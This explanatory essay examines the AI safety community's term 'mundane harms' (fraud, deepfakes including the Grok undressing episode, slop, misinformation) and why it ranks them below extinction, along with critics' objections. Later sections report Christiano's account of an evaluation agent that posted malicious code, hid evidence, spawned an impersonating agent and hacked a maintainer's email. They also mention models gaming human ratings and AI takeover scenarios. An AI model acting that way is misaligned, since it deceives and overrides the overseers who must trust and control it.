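# "Mundane harms": how AI safety writers name and rank fraud, deepfakes, slop and misinformation

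## What "mundane harms" means and which harms it covers

"Mundane harms" means ordinary kinds of damage from AI that fall short of catastrophe. The term covers fraud, misinformation, deepfakes (images, videos or voice recordings made or altered with AI to show things that did not happen) and slop (low-quality content mass-produced with AI). Writers who use the term tend to worry most about the chance that AI kills everyone or permanently ends human control over the future.

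Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes mainly about AI, uses the phrase to describe his newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*. On its "About" page, he says his weekly AI update starts with "mundane utility", meaning the everyday practical benefits of language models, and moves on to "questions of mundane harms and benefits generally". He covers catastrophic and existential risk in a separate paragraph further down, and says he hopes readers will stay for it.

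He writes from within the AI safety community, the researchers, writers and campaigners whose main concern is catastrophic and existential risk. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, says that AI safety differs from the neighbouring field of AI ethics mostly in emphasis. People in AI safety ask what happens once AI can rival humanity for control, while people in AI ethics work on the problems of existing systems, such as bias, deepfake misinformation, privacy, copyright and energy use. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, admits that his own sympathies are with AI safety. Outsiders easily miss the split. Häggström recounts that the quantum computing expert Scott Aaronson thought the two terms were near-synonyms until 2022, when he joined OpenAI to work on safety.

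Some of the confusion comes from the word "safety". According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), many definitions of the field limit it, explicitly or implicitly, to catastrophic harm from future systems. A voice-cloning scam hardly counts as a safety problem under those definitions, so people who adopt them need another term for it, which "mundane harm" provides.

Mowshowitz's weekly posts keep to the order he announces. The heading "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" appeared in *AI #15* in 2023 and still came first in *AI #176 Part 1* in July 2026. Another regular heading, "Deepfaketown and Botpocalypse Soon", covers much of the harm, though its contents have changed. In *AI #86*, from October 2024, it covered reply bots on Twitter, AI companions, chatbots that imitate a real person and a flood of machine-made listings on the game store Steam. By late January 2026, in *AI #153*, it covered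 invented references in scientific papers, propaganda by swarms of bots, and a photograph that the White House had altered to make an arrested woman seem to be crying. In the July post, most of the section was complaints about AI-written prose. "They Took Our Jobs" is also a recurring heading, and hacking has its own section in both 2026 posts. The running order is close to the reverse of the order of importance, with material on controlling machines smarter than people coming late. In *AI #153*, the heading "Aligning a Smarter Than Human Intelligence is Difficult" is number 25 of 27.

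The phrase is rarer than the headings suggest, and *AI #86* doesn't use it. In May 2024 Mowshowitz used it about a Senate working group's plan for AI, which seemed to him at a glance too focused on "winning" to bother about keeping everyone alive "or worrying about other mundane harms either". That month he also called bioweapons and extinction "non-mundane worries". Other writers use close variants. In June 2024 Häggström, summarising a complaint by the science-policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, referred to "the more mundane concerns of AI ethics". The podcast host Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with the policy writer Dean Ball, set catastrophic risks beside "mundane AI safety" and "present-day harms". None of these uses shows who coined the expression.

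### Scale and recovery

Mundane harms such as fraud, slop and fake nudes have little in common except that they fall short of catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines a risk as catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population, some 800 million people, over a wide area. A risk is existential when humanity could never recover from it, either because everyone is dead or because civilisation has permanently lost its prospects. Mundane harm covers everything below these thresholds, so the category is broad enough to include a fraud that emptied the bank accounts of fifty million people.

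Mowshowitz applies a similar test without the numbers. Discussing children and chatbots in *AI #153*, he accepts that society should generally "muddle through", and that companies will get away with some early harms, provided that whatever can go wrong is "bounded". For now, he thinks, the law should concentrate on cases where we might not be able to "mess up and then recover". Because the discussion includes lawsuits over suicides, "recover" must refer to society, since a child who has died cannot recover. The definition therefore depends heavily on whose recovery counts. It also assumes that recoverable harms stay recoverable. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, raises the possibility of accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions interact and together become unrecoverable.

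The usual alternatives to "mundane" are "near-term", "present" and "current", which sort harms by date. Häggström proposes dropping the term "long-term" because using it for civilisation-threatening AI now invites confusion. As late as 2020 or 2021, he writes, people tended to measure the time until such AI in decades, and the most ambitious estimate, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, had a median about thirty years away. By 2024 many estimates had fallen below ten years. His reasoning also applies to "near-term", which no longer distinguishes deepfakes from extinction if extinction could happen this decade.

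The dates mislead in other ways. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests paths by which systems like today's could worsen existential threats that researchers had already identified, so a current system can have effects that are not mundane. A voice-cloning scam in 2035 will also be a mundane harm, though it is not a present one. The term "current harms" is still useful for assessing companies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* includes scores for how well companies' models mitigate such harms, and nobody can score a company on a fraud that has not yet happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise separates damage that general-purpose AI is already causing from risks that have not yet materialised, a division based on evidence that is separate from the division by scale.

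Official and legal lists mostly sort harms by kind rather than size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has three groups: deliberate misuse, malfunction, and systemic effects of wide deployment. A faked phone call from a grandson and an engineered plague would both be misuse. To help organize the more than 1,200 AI bills that American state lawmakers introduced in 2025, *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) divides the harms into six categories, beginning with misinformation and biased automated decisions.

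The closest synonym for "mundane harms" is probably "lower-tier AI risks", which *Ninety-five theses on AI* uses with the spread of deepfakes as its example. That term makes explicit the ranking that "mundane" only implies.

### How large the present harms are

The FBI now counts AI-related fraud separately. Its 2025 report on internet crime, the first to do so, listed 22,364 AI-related complaints and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* put the total for all internet crime that year at just over a million complaints and nearly $21 billion in losses. AI was therefore involved in about 2% of the complaints and 4% of the losses. The average loss per AI-related complaint was roughly $40,000, about twice the average for all complaints. IC3, the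 FBI centre that collects the complaints, recorded a similar total for romance and confidence fraud, $929 million, though some of the same cases may be in both totals.

The AI figure is more likely too low than too high, because it counts only complaints that mention AI, and victims don't notice a good voice clone. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reported the FBI's warning that the number could be an understatement. Of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams, the FBI could confirm that AI played a part in only $632 million. AARP, the American organisation for older people, adds that victims often don't report fraud at all.

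Sexual deepfakes had their largest public episode at the start of 2026. On 31 December 2025, Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok is the chatbot built into his social network X, and users soon found that it would also undress or sexualise women and children in real photographs, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. They made the requests in public replies to other people's posts, and Grok posted the images there too.

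The best-known number from those weeks, 6,700, is an hourly rate, though it is easy to misread as a daily total. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), published on 7 January, attributes it to Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher who analysed the Grok account's images over 24 hours and found about 6,700 every hour that were sexually suggestive or "nudifying". At that rate the day's output was around 160,000. A longer text of the same story, in The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), dates the window to 5 and 6 January and adds that the other top five sites for such material averaged 79 new images an hour. (The newsletter item *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* gives the correct rate but wrongly dates the window to late December.) Grok's rate was more than 80 times that average, though the comparison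 may slightly overstate the gap because Oh's count for Grok includes suggestive pictures that were not nudes.

The New York Times (2026) reached a similar judgement after its own analysis, which found that Grok had produced more sexualised deepfakes in a few days than the collections on other websites contained. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told the paper that this was "industrial-scale abuse of women and girls". Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations. On 8 January X restricted image alteration to paying users, and it later blocked altered pictures of real people in revealing clothes worldwide. On 19 January Bloomberg Law's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) still described government intervention in the United States as limited.

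All this counts as mundane by the tests of scale and recovery, because it affected far less than a tenth of humanity and did not endanger civilisation. Ahmed's description shows how much the word covers. Fifteen months earlier, in *AI #86*, Mowshowitz had given "nudify" bots half a sentence, as an example of something nobody could prevent.

Slop is harder to count because most of it is bad rather than false. In one attempt, GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, announced in January 2026 that more than 50 papers at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, contained AI "hallucinations", such as references to works that do not exist. Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI #153* that the conference had accepted 5,290 papers, so the rate was about 1%. He compared this with a guess from the chatbot Claude that a careful reader would find serious errors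 in a tenth of papers at top venues anyway. Another commentator objected that several of the supposedly invented references were real but badly formatted, though GPTZero's Alex Cui said the company had filtered those out. The figure is a minimum for one kind of carelessness at one conference. It doesn't cover writing like the literary review essay about taste that Mowshowitz complains about in *AI #176 Part 1*, which he recognised as machine-written from its opening sentence. His explanation there is that many people like slop.

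The most recent broad measure for misinformation is a poll of experts, which is weaker evidence than a count. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which researchers question a panel repeatedly and let its members revise their answers in light of the others' responses. The 272 experts rated the severity of false information at 3.44 out of 5 on average. They also put the chance that it would do catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 at 12.8% (confidence interval 8.9% to 18.1%), assuming governments and companies carry on as they are.

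Misinformation is a standard example of a mundane harm, yet here a large panel gives it about a one-in-eight chance of ceasing to be one within a few years. Mowshowitz would presumably think the panel much too gloomy. In *AI #153* he calls misinformation "mostly demand driven" and is struck by how little effect AI propaganda has had so far, although he grants that the cost of faking a social consensus will drop sharply. If the main limit is people's appetite for false stories, a cheaper supply changes less than one would expect. This argument seems reasonable for election rumours, but it is less reassuring about a single convincing fake during a military crisis, which might do serious harm even if people believed it for only a few minutes.

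### Three cases on the boundary

*What Is AI Safety?* argues that the field would do better without a sharp line between catastrophic and other risks. Many risks fall somewhere in between. In *machines of ruthless efficiency*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini describes a range that starts with harms already under way, such as machine learning models making decisions about parole and healthcare, and continues to risks that are more speculative but, in his view, more likely than "Doom" and "still exceptionally bad". Whether a given case is mundane can depend on the criterion used.

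A criminal who uses an AI chatbot to break into a bank and steal money commits an ordinary theft, and banks survive thefts, so the harm is mundane in kind and recoverability. Its scale is harder to call mundane. The need for skilled labour has always limited how many serious attacks anyone could run at once, and OpenAI's safety framework has a danger level, "High", for models that remove such limits, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. In January 2026 the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that its models would reach that level soon. *AI #153* treats this as perhaps the largest practical worry at that stage. Mowshowitz also quotes Nathan Calvin, who expected models that anyone can download to catch up six to eighteen months later, and who feared that individuals would then hold powers that used to belong to states. If many such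 people attacked hospitals, water and electricity together, recovery might be in doubt too, but that is much less certain.

Scale is the first criterion to fail for mass job loss, because unemployment could affect far more than a tenth of the world's population without killing anyone. It still counts as mundane because losing work to a machine is a familiar misfortune from which societies have recovered. Mowshowitz is fairly relaxed about the loss of work itself. In *AI #153* he agrees that unemployment is bad but insists that having to do a job is "centrally a cost, not a benefit". He worries more about what people would live on. In *AI #86* he dismisses as "pure cope" the hope that humans will always keep a comparative advantage at some task. He is still reasonably confident that people would be provided for, so long as humans keep a large share of the world's resources indefinitely.

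If people lose control of resources as well as their jobs, they have no obvious way to recover, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists permanent disempowerment by advanced AI among the existential risks. Mass unemployment is therefore recoverable only if people are not also permanently disempowered, which is the outcome the AI safety community fears most.

The wrongly denied patient is the opposite case. Suppose an insurer relies on a model to approve treatments, the model rejects one that a patient needs, and the patient dies. The harm is mundane in scale, because it affects one person, and in kind, because insurers made such mistakes long before they had AI. The patient cannot recover, however, so the case counts as mundane only because the label refers to recovery by society. Widespread use of the same model makes the harm worse but doesn't change its classification, since an error repeated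 across ten thousand patients is still far below the catastrophic threshold. The error may also be harder to notice than a fake photograph, because refusal letters don't circulate on social media. Curl and Rozenshtein give bias in automated decisions its own category, but neither *AI #86* nor *AI #153* has a heading for machines that deny claims.

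## Why the label ranks these harms below catastrophe

Writing about chatbots that learn a user's habits in order to keep the user hooked, Mowshowitz called the problem "far from my biggest concern" but also "a very real concern". The AI safety community tends to treat mundane harms in this way, conceding them and ranking them low in the same breath. The reasoning has five steps, which different people have defended at different times:

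1. The harms are real.
2. They are bounded, and society can adapt to them or repair them.
3. Nobody can repair extinction.
4. The probability that AI causes extinction is not negligible.
5. Preventing extinction therefore comes first.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to talk openly about existential risk. In a CNN interview that year, which Kasirzadeh cites, he said that his worries were different from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, and that hers were not "existentially serious".

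### Which harms count as real

Writers who concede that mundane harms are real do not accept every harm that critics allege. In *AI Companion Piece*, from 2025, Mowshowitz discusses a warning by the AI policy researcher Miranda Bogen about assistants that pool personal data. If people use one assistant to write work emails, interpret blood tests and plan a budget, nothing stops it from drawing on all of this when they ask for career advice, or when it negotiates with a life insurer for them. "Now ask, why think that is harmful?" Mowshowitz writes. He argues that a human adviser would take the same facts into account, and that a negotiator does better by knowing what the client values.

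He lists five possible objections, including discrimination and the chance that the system misjudges people who have changed, and says that by default he finds none of them persuasive. But he takes seriously the worry that the assistant will serve its developer instead of its user. His answer is convincing for career advice but weaker for insurance, because anything the agent knows may reach the insurer, which could then charge the applicant more.

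Mowshowitz reacted similarly to a finding that an attendee reported from the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. When users asked for career ideas, models suggested "diplomat" to affluent users 90% of the time and "historian" to poor users 75% of the time. He wondered whether this was bias at all, since rich people do have an advantage in diplomacy. In both cases he doubts that there is a harm to rank. He accepts fraud and AI-induced delusions as harms far more readily than discrimination, which is one of the main subjects of AI ethics.

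### Whether society can repair them

Mowshowitz is "not too worried" about personalised assistants because he expects the damage to grow gradually and people to fix it once they can see it. In *AI Companion Piece*, he calls this something "we can probably muddle through".

Political deepfakes are probably the best evidence for this view. In an online discussion among effective altruists, when AI video was still crude, someone asked why convincing fakes were not everywhere, since a state such as Russia had the means and the motive. Another person replied that society already had reasonable defences against fake images, and that Photoshop had long ago made forgery easy, so AI could not make it much easier. The same person argued that bioweapons are different because they are still expensive and each additional person who can make one matters far more. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*,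 Bales (2025) grants that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far, but he thinks this could change.

The person who asked the question had noticed that many arguments for catastrophe assume that once enough people have a dangerous technology, somebody will use it to terrible effect. If this prediction failed for deepfakes, it might fail for other technologies too. The evidence that makes mundane harms look manageable therefore also makes one route to catastrophe look less certain. Another participant thought a bad actor might be saving the best fake for a pivotal moment.

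Scepticism about images protects people only against deception. The women whom Grok users digitally undressed in January 2026 were harmed even when everyone knew the pictures were fake.

Mowshowitz makes his own exception for AI-induced psychosis, in which conversations with a chatbot feed a person's delusions. Here, he writes, "offense is crushing defense". He quotes and agrees with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of such delusions. Mowshowitz expects the problem to do real damage before people try to build defences, if they try at all.

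So far these cases concern one harm at a time. Three papers consider what happens when harms combine, and each proposes a different mechanism.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* borrows the term "risk factor" from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor is not itself an existential catastrophe, but it makes one more likely or makes people less able to respond. Ord's usual example is a war between great powers. In one AI example, recommendation systems spread false claims about vaccines, people lose trust in the authorities and stop cooperating with quarantines, and the next pandemic kills more of them. In another, an AI arms race between two nuclear states leads to a first strike. In both examples, AI only raises the odds of catastrophe, while the virus or the missile directly causes the deaths.

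Kasirzadeh contrasts accumulative risk with "decisive" risk, a sudden event such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In the accumulative version, small disturbances spread through connected systems and grow as other systems build on the errors. Repeated disturbances weaken the whole until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. In her scenario, set in 2040, deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, hijacked household devices attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these harms has to be fatal on its own. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, uses the distinction to argue that a well-known model of how humanity might survive AI omits some threats to human survival.

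Bales, an Oxford philosopher, concentrates on society's capacity to respond. He thinks AI could weaken it in four ways:

- Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, which weakens the state.
- Constant emergencies use up money and attention, as Covid did in British hospitals.
- Rich people can buy protection from many of the harms, so they have less reason to act.
- Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problem is.

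Every other harm then does more damage than it would have alone. Bales traces three paths from there to existential catastrophe. A few people or states could gain lasting control over everyone else. Competition could push institutions to hand most decisions to AI systems that pursue poor substitutes for human welfare, such as GDP. Or an AI could seize power, which would take less ability because a society in crisis would be bad at noticing and resisting the attempt.

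None of the three papers estimates how likely any of this is. Bales says he wants only to show that the possibility deserves attention, and he deliberately leaves out ways AI might help defenders because he is interested in the worst cases. Societies also recover between shocks, which Kasirzadeh allows for. The papers therefore give little reason to expect fraud and slop to end civilisation, but they do give reason to doubt that society can muddle through without being weakened. If each crisis uses up some of the capacity society needs for the next one, someone who cares only about extinction still has a reason to work on disinformation.

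### Why extinction is different

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, classified risks by how many people they affect and how badly. Existential risks rank highest on both scales because they affect almost everyone alive and all later generations, with a severity he calls "crushing". The term covers only losses from which humanity could never recover, so an existential catastrophe is irreparable by definition, but whether an AI disaster would be one is a question of fact.

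Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, described such a disaster in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he defined an AI takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and "call[ing] the shots", as humans do today. Anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a lone citizen trying to stop the American military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or soon afterwards, but he doesn't equate a takeover with extinction. A takeover would be permanent because nobody would have the power to reverse it.

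The subtitle of Patel's (2026) interview, *Paul Christiano*, is "It would be hard for humanity to recover". The argument needs a slightly stronger word than "hard".

### How likely it is

Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the coming century at one in ten. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports Hinton's estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years, and his warning that such numbers "are all just gut feelings".

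Christiano sees a far more urgent risk. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he told the Toronto audience there was "a high risk" of an AI takeover within three years, and meaningful risks even in the next six to twelve months. He puts the risk for the coming year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He also told Patel that, if nobody slows down, there is a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will arrive within a year. If these two one-year figures rest on the same assumptions, he expects a takeover in roughly three out of ten cases in which such a system arrives.

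His alarm is somewhat more persuasive because he changed his mind. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. He had also just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so he is not an industry outsider. Still, the three men are estimating different events over different periods, so averaging their numbers would make no sense.

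Training on human feedback rewards a model for getting high ratings, not for wanting to help, and Christiano and Hinton think that models are learning to game the ratings. Christiano's example, which Field recounts, comes from a safety evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, in order to complete a task. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid the evidence and created a second agent, which posed as a user of the product and vouched for the request. The first agent also hacked the maintainer's email. It deceived a human overseer in pursuit of a goal, as the takeover argument predicts, though this is a long way from a takeover. Hinton adds that in nature, less intelligent systems rarely control more intelligent ones. He compares human oversight of a superintelligence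 to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world as electricity did, profoundly but over decades. Laboratories may invent quickly, but companies still have to build useful products, and organisations, laws and habits have to adapt to them, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that an AI system can do only what people have given it the means to do, and that people can limit those means with access controls, audits and monitoring. They regard catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, as a speculative risk, and they prefer policies that make society resilient to many kinds of damage. Elsewhere they have argued that nobody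 has a sound method for estimating the probability of extinction from AI, so figures like Hinton's are a poor basis for policy.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mostly about adoption, so fast progress in the laboratories does not refute it. They expect slow adoption to give people years of warnings and ordinary accidents from which to learn. The main disagreement is over whether an AI needs wide adoption before it can be dangerous, and Christiano thinks it doesn't. He told Patel that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left humans very little chance of controlling it. If he is right, slow adoption by hospitals and banks offers little protection.

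The argument for putting extinction first does not depend on Christiano's 10% estimate. If he is exaggerating tenfold, the chance is still 1%, and few people would board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing. But someone persuaded by Narayanan and Kapoor would probably decline to give any number, and it is not obvious how to make the argument without one.

### Two meanings of "first"

Bostrom argues for putting existential risk first on the basis of expected value, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. An enormous loss with a tiny probability can have a larger expected value than an ordinary loss that is certain.

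As a hypothetical example, suppose a mundane harm is certain to kill 100,000 people, and there is a 1% chance that AI kills all 8 billion. The expected death toll from extinction is 80 million, which is 800 times larger, so ranking by expected deaths puts extinction first.

Now suppose a fixed budget could either avert a tenth of the mundane harm or lower the probability of extinction by one in a million, from 1% to 0.9999%. The first option saves 10,000 lives. The second saves 8 billion divided by a million, or 8,000 lives in expectation. The mundane harm therefore ranks slightly higher when harms are ranked by what extra effort achieves. The two options would save equal numbers if the budget lowered the probability of extinction by 1.25 in a million. At two in a million, the second option would save more, with 16,000 lives in expectation.

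Counting future generations also changes the result. If extinction would prevent 80 billion more people from living, and their lives count equally, the original one-in-a-million reduction saves 88,000 lives in expectation. The argument depends heavily on this assumption, which people can reasonably reject. Spending the money on the first option reliably saves thousands of people, whereas spending it on the second has a 999,999 in a million chance of making no difference to whether humanity survives.

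The word "mundane" is defensible as a ranking of harms by size of loss. But where a donor or legislator should spend the next dollar depends on how much that dollar would change, and the evidence on this is very uneven. A bank can count the frauds that a new check prevents, but people working to reduce extinction risk have to rely on judgement about whether they are achieving anything, because nobody can observe a one-in-a-million fall in that risk.

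### Rules for mundane harms

The ranking also affects which laws people want. In 2023 Mowshowitz tried to explain why the economist Tyler Cowen and the investor Marc Andreessen, whom he admires, had dismissed AI risk with arguments he thought were bizarrely poor. His theory was that they believed public debate could not handle nuance. People could only favour more or less progress overall, so any talk of AI's dangers would also reduce support for progress in housing, energy and everything else. On this view, new AI rules would favour insiders and "target mundane utility without guarding against danger", so people would lose the everyday benefits of AI and be no safer from extinction.

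Mowshowitz calls this model incomplete but agrees that such a dial "somewhat exists", and says he would turn it up as far as it goes, even knowing that AI might kill everyone. He does not accept that this excuses bad arguments, and he still wants restrictions aimed at preventing extinction.

His comments on actual proposals are more mixed than the theory would suggest. He called the British summit declaration's long passage on fairness, bias, privacy and transparency "fine and highly unobjectionable" and asked whether there was any actual content. His main complaint was that the declaration neglected existential risk. When an attendee proposed regulating social media platforms as national infrastructure, partly to deal with misinformation, he thought the proposal was misplaced because he saw no evidence that misinformation was getting worse overall. But he strongly supported making developers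 liable for harm, which could cover fraud as well as catastrophes, and hoped that insurers would become safety regulators in practice.

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued just before the summit and revoked by President Trump in January 2025, covered a much wider range of harms. Mowshowitz supported its plans for labelling AI-generated content and its cybersecurity programme, which he considered a clear win "unless epically botched". He was more critical of the sections on discrimination and work. He saw "paranoia" in the attention to housing discrimination and predicted that help for displaced workers would be a "boondoggle". He found some of the privacy worries rather silly but was open to caution. He is thus most hostile to rules where he doubts the harm or expects the remedy to backfire, but he does not oppose rules for mundane harms as such.

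Several critics of the order, including the AI researcher Andrew Ng, wanted the government to regulate applications, such as medical software, and leave the underlying models alone. This is sensible for mundane harms, because a regulator can see what goes wrong and then correct it. Mowshowitz objected that a sufficiently capable model is dangerous before anyone applies it to anything, so the rules have to begin with the model. He therefore defended the order's requirement that developers report very large training runs. To show how little work this would take, he imagined the developer of a plainly safe system filling in the form. The developer would state the computing power and the data centre, add that it was running "the industry standard mundane harms evaluation package", and be done.

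## What AI ethics critics object to

AI ethics critics mostly object to the ranking behind the phrase "mundane harms", or to reserving the word "safety" for catastrophes. None of the critics discussed here examines the word "mundane" itself. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), which largely agrees with the critics, uses the word approvingly when it suggests that the "more mundane work" of correcting today's misaligned models may give clues to later dangers.

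The closest thing to an objection to the word "mundane" is a criticism of the similar term "near term". In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) say that "near term" can belittle people who put these issues first by implying that they are short-sighted, and that it is inaccurate because bias and inequality will be around for a long time. "Mundane" doesn't imply a time frame, but it is probably more belittling, since a woman whose face appears in a pornographic deepfake is unlikely to see the harm as ordinary.

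### Ordinary for whom?

On 1 November 2023 the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, gave a speech in London, the day before she attended the British government's AI Safety Summit. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* she agreed that cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons could endanger humanity. She then described an old man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same question about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and about the family of a young father who goes to prison because of biased facial recognition.

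Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, took up the point inside the summit. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak (2023) told ministers and company executives that the fundamental question was "how do we define safety, and crucially, safety for whom?" She wanted people to examine AI systems where they are in use. She also asked what would happen to products already on the market, with known effects on work, privacy and information, while governments planned tests for future ones.

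Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, made the argument more personal in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. When Hinton said that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own, Whittaker took him to mean, "Those aren't existential to me." She argued that biased software does not threaten a rich man with shares in AI start-ups, but that a superintelligence might, because men like him would no longer be the most powerful beings in the world.

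Defenders of the ranking can accept everything Harris said about the victims. They use "existential" for threats to humanity's survival, and an error can ruin one person's life without being such a threat. They can also answer Whittaker that extinction isn't just a problem for the rich, since it would kill the old man and the abused woman too. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, gave a blunt version of this reply in 2023 when an interviewer asked him about biometric surveillance. He said that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". *Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026) quotes him as an example of how the field discounts present victims. Tegmark's statement is true, but extinction would also make cancer and war cease to matter, and nobody takes that as a reason to neglect them.

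Some of this disagreement is about values, so better forecasts would not fully settle it. Bristow and colleagues describe the safety side's research agenda as mainly utilitarian, aimed at protecting as many people as possible, including future generations. They describe the ethics side as egalitarian or prioritarian. Prioritarians give extra weight to helping people who are badly off. They still have good reason to prevent extinction, which would kill the badly off along with everyone else, but they may prefer help that is certain to reach mistreated people now to a tiny reduction in a risk that everyone shares.

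Harris called the threats to humanity as a whole profound and proposed that "AI safety" should cover the "full spectrum" of risk. She did not ask anyone to rank extinction lower. Her question is a good reason to take the old man's case more seriously, but no reason to worry less about bioweapons.

### Speculation and documented harm

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, think the evidence supports the opposite ranking. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they list wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as existing dangers and call AI's potential to wipe out humanity "imagined". Some of their examples get little attention from people who worry about extinction. Management software helps employers underpay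 workers, and contractors do repetitive, often traumatic work labelling data so that chatbots avoid the most toxic output. Bender and Hanna compare language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the fortune-telling toys, and deny that the models understand or reason about anything. They call much of the company research that suggests otherwise "junk science".

Whittaker was just as dismissive of existential risk in a 2023 interview excerpted by The Living Library. She saw no more evidence for it than there had been in 1950. "Ghost stories are contagious," she said, because "it's really exciting and stimulating to be afraid." She told Fast Company that people could still unplug the servers.

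Three academics in Canada and a Google vice-president made a more careful version of the argument in the magazine Noema in 2023. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept that a superintelligence could in theory cause human extinction. But they expect several "checkpoints" along the way where people would notice the danger and could intervene. They argue that AI depends on humans for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would want to keep humans alive at least until mines, factories and shipping could run without them. To kill large numbers of people directly, it would need control of weapons, which governments could refuse to give it.

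Some critics compare the argument for putting extinction first to Pascal's wager, which holds that one should believe in God, however unlikely his existence, because hell would be infinitely bad. They observe that an asteroid could also destroy humanity, yet governments spend relatively little on preventing a strike because one is improbable. They would let research on existential risk continue, but they object to treating the risk as a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war.

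Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reply that most of these checkpoints come too late. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so the reply is not from a neutral party.) A superintelligence would by definition be far better than people at planning and persuasion. It could make money on financial markets, impersonate people with deepfakes and get what it needed without anyone deciding to hand over control. The checkpoints before anyone builds such a system look more useful. Swoboda and colleagues interpret the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, as an attempt to use one.

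The comparison with Pascal also works only if the probability is tiny. In 2026, Christiano gave a 10% chance of an AI takeover in the coming year. If astronomers gave an asteroid the same chance of hitting the Earth within a year, governments would presumably spend a great deal on stopping it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) criticises an editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about AI doomsday. As its title suggests, the bigger the possible disaster, the lower the bar for taking it seriously. A demand for documented harm can never be met in the case of human extinction, because nobody would be left to document it.

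Brookings made a more conditional case in July 2025, recommending that policymakers and researchers spend most of their time on urgent harms because progress towards general intelligence seemed to be slowing. In a survey it cited, 76% of 475 AI researchers thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. Brookings also found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician.

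That last claim has not held up well. By late 2026 AI agents were doing a growing share of the leading laboratories' research. Brookings had also warned that building generally intelligent systems before solving alignment would be extremely risky, and it advised waiting because it thought there was plenty of time. Someone who accepts its reasoning should now rank extinction higher. Bender and Hanna's doubts about whether models can solve problems outside their training data have held up no better. But their evidence about wrongful arrests and underpaid workers still stands, because capable systems can harm people too.

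### Who gets to use the word "safety"

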